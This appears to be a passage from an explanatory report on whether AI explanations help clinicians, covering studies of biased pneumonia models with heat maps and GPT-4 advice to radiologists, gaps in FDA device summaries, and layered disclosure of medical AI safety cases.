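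Each participant saw two cases without AI, to establish a baseline, and then six with a model's predictions. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to see heat maps as well. According to The Hospitalist, a ninth case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

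Participants were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table shows how much this changed with each kind of help:

| Help given | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The true effect could be zero or a moderate benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave much of the harm. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use this clue, a doctor had to notice that the map marked bone, realise that bone density is a poor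 indicator of pneumonia, and discount the prediction.

These figures also show how an average can conceal the harm. Suppose a share s of a hospital's cases receives biased predictions. Using the results without heat maps, the average change in accuracy is

2.9(1 − s) − 11.3s.

This stays positive until s reaches about 20%. With heat maps, the share is about 33%, though the estimates are too uncertain for the difference to mean much. If the bias affected only the 10% of patients who were over 80, average accuracy at the hospital would rise by about 1.5 points while its oldest patients got worse diagnoses. A regulator would need results broken down by age to notice this.

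The participants worked on written cases, whereas doctors who use one model every day might learn to recognise its mistakes. The explanations in the study were heat maps, which are only one kind. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. A control group worked alone, and three groups received advice from GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have long surpassed. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw five possible diagnoses, and the third saw step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis.

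Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but some of the gain may have come from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. That one extra correct case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the advice was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats, the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this also removed cases in which the advice might have made the most difference.

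The radiologists' responses to wrong advice give little support to the idea that step-by-step reasoning exposes errors. When both the diagnosis and the accompanying text were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the single diagnosis. With the list of five, they adopted a wrong first suggestion 80.0% of the time. Doctors are used to such lists, which may have made the advice more persuasive. The cases with wrong advice differed somewhat between formats, so these comparisons are approximate.

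The evidence on explanations in medical imaging is thin. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. They always saw the heat map last, so that increase might have come from looking at the scan again.

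Another study in the review found that counterfactuals gave people better understanding and more trust and satisfaction than two other methods. Its 118 participants were not medical experts. Trust is also a poor measure of success if people trust a model even when it is wrong. Winfield and colleagues likewise warn that transparency may lead to over-confidence.

A developer can test whether the content of its explanations matters. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test in ten cases. The researchers shuffled the reasons given for a model's suggested insulin doses and showed them to doctors without saying they were faulty. If doctors decide equally well with shuffled reasons, the real ones probably add little. If shuffled reasons make doctors just as confident as real ones do, the explanations could do harm.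 For a safety case, such a test on the intended users would be better evidence than a survey of whether they like the explanations.

### What the public can read about approved devices

Explanations often fail to reveal that a model is biased, so doctors and patients have more reason to want facts about how the developers tested it. For US medical devices, the main public source is the summary that the FDA publishes after clearing a device. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Wu and colleagues examined the summaries for 130 AI devices. Of these, 59 did not give the number of patients or cases in the test, 93 did not report testing at more than one site, and only 17 mentioned performance in different demographic groups.

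Summaries for later devices were still incomplete. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) reviewed 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found that 53.3% of the summaries omitted training set size, 46.7% omitted study design and 95.5% omitted demographic information.

FDA reviewers see documents that the public does not, so a manufacturer may have done a test even if the summary leaves out the figure. But a hospital choosing between two pneumonia models can't tell whether an unreported test was done, and a doctor can't check whether it included patients like their own.

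### Different amounts for different readers

Publishing a full set of test results might identify patients, and publishing details of a model's weaknesses might help an attacker. Some explanations also involve other people's data. For example, the training examples that most influenced a patient's result are other patients' X-rays. A robotaxi that records more for accident investigators also records more pedestrians. It could reduce this conflict between investigation and privacy by continuously overwriting its recordings and keeping only the minutes around an incident.

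A long document can also hide what matters. Porter and colleagues warn that a developer might supply excessive information to distract people from its real intentions. Even if the developer has no such motive, a patient will probably not find one important error rate in a 300-page file.

Layered disclosure deals with these problems by giving each reader a different amount of detail. The UK's data protection regulator recommends this for assurance cases, the broader family to which safety cases belong. In ICO's *Annexe 5*, which is under review because of a change in the law, the person affected by a decision receives a plain summary. Experts, independent assessors and auditors can read a fuller version of the argument. Evidence that is commercially sensitive or private stays in a repository that only a limited group can open. For the pneumonia model, the layers might look like this:

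| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Patients and the public | Purpose, error rates, groups with too little test data, and how to complain |
| Doctors and hospitals | The same, with the training population, label definition, threshold and results by age, sex and scanner |
| Independent assessor | The full safety case, development records, test data and access to the model |

The assessor's extra detail can reveal failures that don't show in the published results. Suppose those results show that the model missed 20 of 400 pneumonia cases in patients over 70, or 5%. Ten of the 400 patients were over 90 and came from one small hospital, and the model missed five of them. Publishing that result separately might let neighbours identify a patient, so the developer has a reason to combine the groups. The assessor can still see the five misses in ten cases, which are too few for a precise rate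 but enough to justify requiring more tests on very old patients before approval, or a warning in the public summary.

Under this arrangement, the public has to trust an assessor whose evidence they can't see, and an independent adviser failed to prevent the errors in the Nimrod safety case. Some safeguards would make that trust more reasonable. The assessor could sign the public summary after checking it against the full case. The summary could list the kinds of evidence withheld, with a reason for each. The developer could publish a hash of the full safety case, so that investigators could confirm that nobody had changed it after an accident. An outside authority could also settle disputes about what counts as a trade secret, as the EU court's ruling suggests.

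Trade secrecy is also a weaker objection to disclosing the top two layers than it may appear, because error rates, test populations and known limits reveal little about how to build a competing model. A company has a better case for protecting its weights, code and raw data. Patients have little use for these, and an assessor can examine them in confidence.

Writing a good summary takes more than shortening the technical file. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, argue that documents such as datasheets are nowhere near enough by themselves, and that affected people should take part while developers are still building the system and its assurance case. Patients might point out, for example, that the summary gives the share of pneumonia cases the model finds but not the chance that a positive result is wrong. The developer can then test a new draft by asking other patients how many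 of every 100 positive results are false alarms. If most answer 10 when the right number is 50, the summary needs rewriting.
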